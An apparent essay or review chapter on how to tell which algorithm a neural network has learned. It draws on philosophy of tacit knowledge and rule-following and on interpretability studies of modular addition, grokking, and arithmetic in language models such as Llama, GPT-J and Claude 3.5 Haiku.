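Gareth Evans proposed a test for such rules in 1981, using a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. For example, the name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means "is bald". One theory of the language has 100 axioms, one per sentence, such as "*Fa* is true if and only if John is bald". Another has 20 axioms, one per word, plus a rule for combining a name with a predicate. Both theories give all 100 sentences the same meanings, so we can't choose between them by asking a speaker what each sentence means.

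Evans looked instead at what causes the speaker's understanding. The 20-axiom theory is true of a speaker if a single internal state helps to explain how the speaker understands all ten sentences that contain *a*, and the same holds for every other word. A speaker with one state per word who has learned *Fb* and *Ga* can understand *Fa* on first hearing it. If an injury destroys the state for *a*, the speaker can no longer understand any of the ten sentences. A speaker with one state per sentence has to learn *Fa* separately, and could lose it and still understand the other nine.

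Martin Davies later turned this into a general requirement, the mirror constraint. Wherever the theory uses one axiom to derive several meanings, the speaker must have one state that helps to explain all the corresponding abilities. He also considered a theory that includes the combining rule in each predicate's axiom instead of stating it separately. This theory and Evans's predict the same effects when a speaker learns or loses a single word, but different effects when speakers revise how they combine words. Suppose speakers find out that joining a name to a predicate says that the predicate *used to* apply. If they have one combining rule, a single correction changes every sentence, but if they have ten predicate axioms, they have to make the correction ten times.

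None of this requires speakers to believe the axioms. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends the mirror constraint while setting out arguments that a speaker's relation to the axioms can't be a belief or anything similar. The constraint is about causes, so it also applies to networks. An interchange intervention tests for the same kind of common cause. If *lexrel* exists in BERT, one state should affect the answer in the same way whichever nouns produced it.

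Since the criterion applies word by word, a speaker can meet it in part. Suppose a speaker understands all 100 sentences but has a common state for only seven names and seven predicates, and learned every sentence containing any other word separately. The 49 sentences made from those 14 words depend on 14 states and the combining rule, while the remaining 51 need a state each. That makes 65 states for words and sentences, compared with 20 under the theory that gives each word a state and 100 under the theory that gives each sentence its own.

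Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar distinction for programs in the 1980s. Two programs are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input, and strongly equivalent if they also compute it by the same steps. To infer which steps people use, he relied partly on timing, since different procedures slow down on different problems. Timing is little help with a network like BERT, which does the same number of operations for any two inputs of the same length.

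### Thirty networks with perfect scores

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry an internal state forward. Each network had six hidden units and was trained to report, after every bit, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 networks always answered correctly.

To find which units carried this information, the researchers ran a network on two different three-bit openings, swapped the states of some units between the runs, and then gave both runs the same three-bit ending. A swap succeeded if the answer was right for the opening that the swapped states came from, followed by the shared ending. There are only 512 combinations of two openings and an ending, so the researchers could calculate the exact success rate for every set of units. The smallest set that succeeded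 more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

They did the same with attention heads in GPT-2 and five models of the same design, which were trained the same way as each other except for the random seed. The task was again to find the name that appears only once in a sentence, and all six models were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. At a threshold of 90%, GPT-2 needed three heads and the other five models needed two. At 95%, some of the five needed two and others three.

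The circuits do differ, but they could still implement the same algorithm. All 30 recurrent networks may keep track of odd and even and spread that information over more or fewer units. The counts also depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 95%, two heads are enough if the best pair succeeds 95.1% of the time, but if training lowers that to 94.9%, the count rises to three. In one language model, the count went from two to three and back during the second half of training. These exchanges, like the earlier ones on GPT-2's copying heads, also reveal little about how the model chose the name.

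### What a finite number of tests can establish

He and colleagues also worked out when experiments of this kind can establish a claim. The researcher states a claim, such as "these two heads succeed in more than 90% of exchanges", and lists the available interventions and measurements. For every possible mechanism that would make the claim false, we then ask how much its results would differ, on average per test, from those of the real network. The information distance, *D*\*, is this difference for the mechanism that is hardest to tell apart from the real network, when the researcher chooses the most revealing mix of tests.

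If *D*\* is zero, no number of tests can establish the claim. If it is positive, tests can establish it. Any method that is sure to do so eventually, and accepts a false claim with a probability of at most α, needs an average of at least

ln(1/α) / *D*\*

tests. Suppose a set of heads really succeeds 95% of the time. The hardest alternative is a set that succeeds exactly 90% of the time, and with α = 0.05 the formula gives about 180 tests. If the true rate is 91%, it gives about 5,200. The gap has shrunk to a fifth, but the number of tests has grown almost thirtyfold.

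*D*\* can be exactly zero for someone who sees only outputs, as it is for the two ways of adding three digits. He and colleagues built a less obvious example by pairing a network of four noisy units that has loops with a chain of units that has none. Two steps after any input, both produce each output with the same probability, so output readings taken at that moment can never tell them apart. Also recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials.

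The wording of a claim also affects how many tests it takes to establish. To show that some set of at most two heads is enough, we need to find only one such set. To show that no single head is enough, we have to rule out every head, which took about a thousand interventions in the models the researchers tested. Ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. For seven larger language models, the researchers preregistered 223 claims about sufficient sets, along with the expected number of tests. They established 220 of the claims, and 89% of the test counts fell within the predicted range. Among three models of one family that recalled capital cities almost perfectly, the one with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while the smaller and larger ones needed exactly three.

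The guarantee covers only the claim as stated. A claim about how many heads carry the answer is fairly easy to establish but also fairly uninformative. For a claim about an algorithm, someone still has to specify which exchanges the algorithm's steps predict, and which rival algorithms predict something else.

### Clocks and pizzas

Researchers have studied modular addition more closely than almost any other task for small networks. It wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, examined a small transformer that added numbers modulo 113 and proposed a procedure that later researchers called the clock.

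The clock procedure turns each number into an angle. It places *a* and *b* on a circle at the angles *wa* and *wb*, and finds the point at the angle of their sum from

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

and the matching formula for the sine. Each possible answer *c* then gets the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is right. On a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high. The transformer therefore used five circles, on which the numbers go round at different rates, and added the scores. Only the right answer scores highest on all five.

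*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described another procedure, which starts with the same circle but averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite. On the clock, all three pairs add up to 4, and their midpoints are all on the line from 2 to 8. Every total has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is on, like finding a slice of pizza.

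The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs, while the pizza algorithm needs only sums and absolute values, which an ordinary layer can compute easily. But the pizza algorithm can't tell apart pairs of numbers that lie on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 6 and 12, although the first pair adds up to 4 modulo 12 and the second to 6. More generally, the pizza's score is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle.

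Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed, so that it combined the two inputs, *a* and *b*, in the same way every time. Both learned addition modulo 59 perfectly. The researchers then removed all but a few of the circles from the networks' representations of the numbers. With three circles left, the standard network was still always right, while the fixed-attention network got 91.4%. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain differences between *a* and *b*, as the pizza procedure predicts. The standard network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference.

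So the second network answered every question correctly because it ran several imperfect copies of a procedure in parallel, and the copies could make up for each other's errors. Each copy alone would count as a partial implementation of addition. Zhong and colleagues also suspected that some networks were hybrids that used the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others. By their measure, about two thirds of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy did not arrange the numbers in circles at all, and the procedures these networks used remained largely unexplained.

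In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later examined the units after the attention step in the published clock network. For a given circle, the inputs were spread over a disc, as midpoints are. The units responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close together, a pattern previously used to identify the pizza. Across hundreds of trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable in this respect. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

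*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) had already argued that clocks and pizzas are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers close together on that circle, and only the right answer is in every group. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us pick out 10 from the numbers below 91 if we know its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. The paper compares clocks and pizzas to two programs that use the same search method, one written with a linked list and the other with a queue.

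The difference that Zhong and colleagues found when they removed circles remains under the new interpretation, but what it is evidence for changes. Both networks have learned "the algorithm" if that means narrowing down the answer on several circles, but perhaps neither has if it means multiplying sines and cosines. A claim that a network has learned an algorithm is therefore incomplete until we know how finely the algorithm is divided into steps.

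### A table and a procedure in the same network

Whichever description is right, the general procedure takes time to form. Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most of the test pairs. Much later, it improved fairly suddenly and got nearly all the test pairs right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

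The frequencies of the five circles made it possible to see what was happening in between. Deleting them from the output scores removes the general procedure but should leave most of a memorised table, while deleting everything else does the reverse. For the first 1,400 or so passes through the training data, the network did equally well on the training pairs without the five frequencies, so it was relying on the table. Over the next 8,000 passes it still got the training pairs right, but deleting the frequencies did more and more damage. Its performance on new pairs hardly changed during this time, but improved between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the network lost the rest of the table.

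The network kept answering the training pairs correctly for thousands of passes while the causes of those answers changed. Evans's speakers have either one state per word or one state per sentence, but this network had something like both for the same inputs. After 5,000 passes, it was partway through the change. We can measure how much the procedure contributed to its answers at that point, but there may be no further fact about whether the network had learned the procedure.

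Weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, seems to drive the shift from the table toward the general procedure. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that training favors the general procedure because it produces equally strong scores with smaller weights. The paper can't measure the strength of the table and the procedure directly, so it estimates them from the score that each gives to the right answer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains the frequencies as the result of a kind of lottery, in which the random starting weights give some of them an early advantage. The revisions to the clock change the account of how the network combines *a* and *b*, but largely don't affect the finding that the table and the procedure coexist.

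### Why not just look at the answers?

Someone who only wants correct sums may reasonably not care which algorithm a network uses. There are 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59, and a network that gets them all right cannot fail on a new one. We say that two children can both add even if one carries and the other counts up. Requiring a particular procedure can seem arbitrary, especially when specialists with full access to the weights disagree about which one a network uses. Any accurate network also matches any algorithm if the maps between them can be complicated enough. Perhaps we should give up a definition under which thirty flawless networks have learned different things because they use two, three or four units.

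This seems right to us as an account of ability, because a network that always gives the right answers modulo 59 can add modulo 59, however it does so. But when we say it has learned a particular algorithm, we are also predicting what will happen when someone damages the network, trains it on something else or gives it new kinds of input. We can't make those predictions from a list of right answers alone.

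The results of damaging or retraining a network need careful interpretation, though. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with two versions of the learning rule. By all their checks, both versions led networks to learn the same procedure based on circles, with accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6% on new pairs. Judging by the strength of the neurons' outgoing connections, one version concentrated the computation in about 154 of the 256 neurons in a layer, while the other spread it over nearly all of them.

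| Test | Concentrated | Spread out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, weakest first, with accuracy still above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Passes needed to learn subtraction (1,410 for a new network) | 640 | 1,540 |
| Passes needed to learn multiplication (1,200 for a new network) | 1,800 | 1,940 |

Two networks with almost the same accuracy can behave very differently later on, and checking only their answers would not reveal this. But these two networks also used the same algorithm. Much of the concentrated network's advantage in learning subtraction came from neurons it hardly used for addition. With those neurons removed, it needed 1,204 passes to learn subtraction instead of 652. Morrison's proposal to identify an algorithm by what a network learns quickly would probably assign these two networks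 different algorithms, although they differ largely in spare capacity.

Evans's test depends on *which* abilities disappear together, and the total number lost is a much cruder measure. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle, the failures depended on the difference between *a* and *b*, as we would expect if the network averages two points. We would have no reason to expect that pattern from a memorised table. Sager and colleagues' totals measure how robust a network is, but they could differ between networks that use the same algorithm and be similar for networks that use different ones.

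The simplest reason not to rely on answers alone is that a network can be right on every input tested and wrong on new ones. Nanda and colleagues' network got the training pairs right after both 1,400 and 14,000 passes, but only the later version got the remaining pairs right. After training on MoNLI, DeBERTa was right on every sentence with one negation but wrong on most sentences with two. Defenders of the behavioural view can reply that these networks do differ in behaviour, and that we hadn't tested enough of it. That is true, but outside small tasks like modular addition we can never test every input, and we ask about the algorithm to predict behaviour on the inputs we haven't tested.

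### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

All the tests so far require someone to propose an algorithm first. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks work the same way, without requiring anyone to specify the algorithm. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

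The method starts by making variants of each network. It changes only components that earlier tests found irrelevant to the task, so a variant should still work the same way as the original. It then tests whether the first network's internal states are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the second network, where similarity means how well a linear map can translate one set of states into the other. If the two networks share an explanation, the variant and the second network should each be closer about half the time. If the variant is always closer, the two networks probably don't share an explanation. After comparisons in both directions, the method gives a score, called congruity, from 0 (the variant is always closer) to 1 (an even split).

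Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose workings they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10. They wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list and two that count. They then translated each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks built from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks built from different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks, so the score seems to reflect broad similarities as well as exact matches.

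They also compared GPT-2 models with Pythia models on the task of finding the name that appears only once. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. These scores agree with the earlier studies, but they're weaker evidence than the result for the hand-written programs. Models in a family share a design and much of their training data, which could make their internal states similar even if they handled this task differently. Two of the comparisons across families also gave unexpectedly high scores.

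The method still requires knowing which components don't matter for the task, so researchers have to find the circuit even though they don't have to explain it. It also can't show whether two matching networks use the intended algorithm, since two networks that had memorised the same table would match as well. One could instead compare a trained network with one built by hand to follow the algorithm. A high score would be evidence that the trained network follows it too, provided that linear similarity is as reliable for trained networks as it was for the 600 that Sun and Toneva built.

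## Do language models add by one algorithm or by many partial rules?

Addition is a good place to apply these tests because everyone knows one algorithm for it and several research groups have studied how language models do it internally. The groups have reported neurons that follow rules of thumb, numbers arranged on a helix, two parallel paths, and separate circuits for separate digits. Some groups examined the same models, so part of the variety must come from how they describe their findings.

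### The steps of the school method

Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. In column *i*, the school method adds the two digits to get a raw sum, *r*ᵢ, and then adds the incoming carry, *c*ᵢ, which is 0 in the first column. The answer's digit, *s*ᵢ, and the next carry follow from the total:

*s*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ) mod 10, and *c*ᵢ₊₁ = 1 if *r*ᵢ + *c*ᵢ ≥ 10, otherwise 0.

For 36 + 59, the units column sums to *r*₀ = 15, so the digit *s*₀ is 5 and the carry *c*₁ is 1. The tens column sums to *r*₁ = 8, and the carry makes *s*₁ equal to 9. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides the work of a transformer trained on five-digit sums into similar steps. The network learned the last digit much faster than the others, as expected, because it is the only digit that never depends on a carry.

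The school method of addition works from right to left, but language models write from left to right. Llama 3 has a single token for every number up to 999, so it has to produce 95 in one pass through the network. Gemma 2 has one token per digit and writes the 9 before the 5, so it must account for the carry from the ones column before it writes the ones digit.

If a model first writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1", later passes can read the carry from the text. The model and its text together can follow the school method of addition even if no single pass does. If the model uses a calculator or a short program, the tool does the adding and the model only has to copy the numbers correctly. Most interpretability experiments study models that answer at once, without written steps or tools.

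### Neurons that each favour some answers

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. The MLPs, blocks of neurons that process each position separately, then compute the answer. About 200 neurons in each middle and late layer, or 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough to get the right answers.

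The researchers plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to remainders, for example when the first number was even, or to patterns of digits. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator, 91% matched at least one such rule. A neuron matched a rule if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with the prompts that fit the rule.

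Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applies, and by less on other prompts. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" whose small contributions add up to the right answer, rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised table. Prompts the models got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons on average than those they got right, although the researchers had expected failures where too few rules applied. On the prompts the models got wrong, the neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

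However, many of these rules concern the result, and a neuron can't respond to results between 150 and 180 unless the model has already combined the two numbers, at least roughly. Several such rules together can also determine an answer exactly. For 36 + 59, "between 90 and 99", "odd" and "a multiple of 5" leave only 95. The neurons' response patterns show how a model represents partial information about the sum, but not how it obtained that information.

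### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. The researchers approximated a model's internal state for a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and

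cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, at a position that repeats every *T* numbers. A point that moves around a circle while also moving along a line traces a helix, so the whole structure is called a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model with a wrong first number and replaced the state at that number with the helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state, 6.13 for nine directions chosen only to capture as much variation as possible, and 3.09 for a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the good fit.

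On such a helix, a model could add by rotating, without carrying, like the clock procedure in small networks. On the circle of 10, 36 is six tenths of a turn from the start and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which gives a last digit of 5. On the circle of 100, the two rotations add up to 0.95 of a turn. Neighbouring answers on this circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, but answers ten apart are separated by 36 degrees. Once the smaller circles have fixed the last digit, an error of less than 18 degrees on the large circle does not change the answer. The straight line then distinguishes 95 from 195.

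In GPT-J, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for the two numbers into a helix for their sum, and later layers read the answer from it. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication of sines and cosines needed to compute the sum by rotation, so they have stronger evidence that the model represents the sum on a helix than that it uses rotation to compute it. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models they tested, and they think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

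GPT-J's mistakes fit this account better than they fit the school method. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Forgetting to carry also gives an answer ten too low, but only when the last digits add up to at least 10. GPT-J's answers were not significantly more likely to be ten too low in those cases. Most of its wrong answers had the right position on the circle of 10 but were the wrong number among those that share it.

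### Two paths to 95

Researchers who traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 found two parallel paths. One uses approximate values, with internal features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to one for "ends in 5". Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

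| Step | School method | Two paths | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine the last digits | 6 + 9 = 15 | Recognise the pair 6 and 9 | Partly |
| Last digit of the answer | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Carry | 1 | No separate carry | No |
| Raw sum of the tens digits | 3 + 5 = 8 | No separate sum | No |
| Approximate total | Not needed | About 92 | No |
| Final step | Write 9 and 5 side by side | Choose the number near 92 that ends in 5 | No |

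Both methods can get the last digit of the answer from a memorised table of one-digit sums, but they get the tens differently. The approximate path doesn't need a carry, because it estimates the sum of the full numbers, 36 and 59, including their last digits. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the answer is the nearest number with the right last digit.

An interchange intervention could distinguish the school method from the two-path account. Suppose the base is 36 + 59 and the source is 31 + 54. Both answers end in 5, but only the base requires a carry. If the model uses the school method, replacing everything it computes for the ones column with the source's values should remove the carry and change the answer to 85. If it uses two paths, replacing the last-digit path's values should leave the answer at 95.

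Interventions on Haiku support the separation between the approximate and last-digit paths. Suppressing the approximate features left the last-digit path intact, while suppressing the feature for last digits 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over several neighbouring numbers. The same feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the model had to predict the year 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This suggests that the model reuses a general step rather than recalling a memorised response to written sums.

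When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the school method, including the carry. A trace of the answer it had just given showed the same two paths, so its description of how it computed that answer was wrong. Haiku may well have learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, which would not require access to its own computation. It could still follow the school method if it wrote out the columns before answering.

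Similar features occur in other models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that track the last digit of the sum, its tens digit, or its remainder after division by another number. The tens digit of the finished sum already includes any carry, so a neuron that tracks it isn't evidence of the separate carrying step used in the school method.

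### Separate digits and a missing carry

The strongest evidence that language models add in something like columns comes from Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*. They looked for neurons whose activity distinguishes different additions in one column, such as 7 + 1 and 2 + 6, whatever the other digits are. They then exchanged these neurons' states between two three-digit sums with no carries. For example, the base 347 + 231 gives 578 and the source 261 + 512 gives 773. Exchanging only the neurons for the last digit should change the base's answer to 573.

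In Llama 3 8B, the exchange changed only the intended digit in 51% of tests for the last digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. Both models answered every sum correctly without interventions. The columns are therefore partly separate, but far from completely. In the smaller model, the last-digit exchange lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points on average and raised that of the intended answer by 31. About 30 points went to numbers that no combination of digits from the two original answers could produce.

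Baeumel and colleagues also tested carrying. They kept 347 + 231 as the base but changed the source to 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The exchange should give 582 if the last-digit neurons held the raw sum, 12, and 572 if they held only the digit 2. The probability of answers like 572 rose much more than that of answers like 582. The last-digit neurons therefore seem to hold *s*₀ but not *c*₁, so any carry must come from somewhere else.

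The simplest two-path account also has trouble explaining this result. If the approximate path still held a value close to 578, Llama should have answered 582, the nearest number ending in 2. The answer 572 suggests that Llama had already determined the tens digit separately, or had at least narrowed the sum to the 570s.

It is harder to show that language models use a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that their internal states form groups around the ten possible digits, and that each group divides according to the incoming carry. The states therefore contain information about the carry, but this doesn't show that a model uses it as one. Sutter and colleagues' match to a carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B was probably spurious. A small model can learn a carry, however. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained one on multiplication with a space before each digit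 of the answer, and the model represented the incoming carry at that space. According to the paper, this is consistent with the findings on large models, because their training data never forced them to carry systematically.

### Six months after August

A model with a general procedure for addition should use it for more than written sums. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could move six places around it. It works the same way for weekdays and for hours on a 24-hour clock.

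The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where this happens. Just before the MLP in layer 18, exchanging the starting month or the number of months had the predicted effect over 95% of the time. Just after the MLP, exchanging the starting month worked far less often, but exchanging the result worked almost every time. They then moved the result from a question about months into an ordinary sum. In over 60% of tests, Llama answered with the total before conversion, such as 14, or with that total plus 100. Moving the result never made Llama more likely to answer with a month. Even when Llama had got the question about months wrong, moving the result revealed the right total 63% of the time.

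These exchanges are good evidence for an intermediate variable because they change the answer to a different task in a predictable way. Stored answers about months would not yield 14 for "six months after August".

In layer 18 of Llama, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, do most of the addition. Removing them lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Two of them register whether the sum is odd or even, and removing those two made neighbouring answers more likely. Llama can thus combine several imprecise values into a precise one. However, the researchers had to use ten times the normal strength to change answers by setting the positions on the circles directly, so other parts of the network may also carry the sum.

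*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) made a similar comparison between arithmetic problems written in symbols, as word problems and as Python code. In three Llama 3 models, many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats and followed the same kinds of rule. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying the shared neurons' states from the successful run into the failed run corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. This shows that late layers can use the same states in every format, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the failures, because states from a successful run on the same numbers may already contain the answer.

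### Mistakes in long sums

Studies of single passes mostly use two- or three-digit numbers. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add numbers of up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 2025 models that have since been superseded.

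In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold three digits each and other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column's total is 9, or fails to carry when it is 10. For 11 + 19, it might begin the answer with a 2 instead of a 3. Other carrying mistakes were much rarer.

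Bie and colleagues found that a formula roughly describes the close carry errors. If a model has an independent probability *p* of getting each of *n* borderline columns wrong, its chance of getting them all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1% and 15 columns, the chance is about 86%. Several models made fewer mistakes at the last borderline column than the formula predicts.

With the school method, checking whether a total is at least 10 is no harder for 10 than for 17, but a mechanism that estimates size can easily confuse 9 and 10. The errors therefore suggest that carrying depends on an approximate mechanism. But the study examined only the models' answers, which they write over many passes, and some of the models can reason before answering. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short Python script and did much better. Its remaining mistakes came from not using the tool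 or from miscopying the result, so they are little evidence of how the network adds.

### Fragments, another algorithm, or none?

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the rules of thumb may be fragments of digit circuits. For example, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 detects a hundreds digit of 9, and one that responds to even results detects an even last digit. In a small sample of neurons from Llama 3 8B, the rules mostly matched the circuit each neuron belonged to. This supports the idea that models perform some steps of the school method, especially finding the last digit. But the method also needs carries, and no experiment on a large model has found convincing evidence of them. Groups of neurons whose activity repeats every 20 or 50 numbers also don't correspond to single digits.

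Alternatively, the rules could be steps of a different algorithm, which finds the sum's remainders for several divisors, estimates the sum's size, and chooses the number that fits both. It is complete because it always gives the right answer if the remainders are right and the estimate is close enough. The helix, Haiku's two paths and the neurons in layer 18 all support some version of it, and the total of 14 for a question about months is especially good evidence.

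Nikankin and colleagues argue that language models do not add by a single coherent algorithm. In their favour, the rules' contributions overlap, no one rule is essential, and the models they studied make mistakes that a robust procedure would not. But in the causal sense, an algorithm needs only intermediate variables and a rule for combining them, and adding up many neurons' support for each answer is such a rule. Their objection is more convincing as a claim about generality, because 3,200 separate rules could fit the known sums without extending to others. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) takes the middle view that a single label such as "addition mechanism" can hide several interacting parts.

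Calling these rules heuristics is part of the problem, because a remainder rule is a heuristic if we compare the network with the school method, but a proper step if we compare it with the method of remainders and size. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, studied a clearer case of heuristics, in which models decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. For nearly equal lengths, two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 76% of the variation in one model's preferences, while the exact difference in length explained only 2%. These cues can favor different answers, and then one of them must be wrong. The addition rules "ends in 5" and "about 92" are both true of 95 and never conflict.

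This view resolves much of the apparent disagreement. Nikankin and colleagues examined single neurons in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, while Kantamneni and Tegmark examined whole vectors in the same models. A neuron that responds to every fifth sum can follow a remainder rule, help place the sum on a circle, and belong to a last-digit circuit. We think the method of remainders and size is the best-supported description of how Llama 3.1 8B computes small sums, although how the model computes each remainder is only partly clear.

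The studies still disagree about how models compute the tens digit. An approximate total and a separate tens circuit predict different answers when the last digit changes. Baeumel and colleagues' carry test favours the separate circuit, but they used three-digit numbers, while the helix and two-path studies used numbers below 100. GPT-J represents numbers from 100 upwards differently from smaller ones, so a model may not add 347 and 231 the way it adds 36 and 59.

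## Can tests on some inputs show how a network handles the rest?

Most of the evidence about how language models add comes from numbers of two or three digits, but addition has no largest case. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke asked how any record of past sums could determine the answers to new ones. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic objects that you have always used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*:

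*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Your past sums fit both functions. The sceptic says you should answer 5 if you want to go on using the word as you always have. The choice of 57 doesn't matter, because everyone has only added numbers up to some limit.

Kripke calls the suggestion crazy, but he wants to know which fact refutes it. The sceptic asks what fact about you made "plus" mean addition, without questioning your memory or your arithmetic. You could mention a rule you learned, such as counting two heaps together, but you have only counted finitely many heaps, so "count" could have a quus-like meaning too.

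We want to know what a network will do, not what it means by "plus". Its weights determine its output for every input it can take, and we can check a single case, such as 68 + 57, by running it. The difficulty is with inputs that nobody has run, and the replies to Kripke are useful here because they address how to infer some cases from others.

### Dispositions, simplicity and the community

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews these replies. The most popular is that you meant addition because you were disposed to give the sum, even for pairs nobody asked you about. But some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry answers 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions fix meaning,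 then 28 is right for that person. Kripke adds that what you mean determines how you *should* answer, which may differ from how you will answer.

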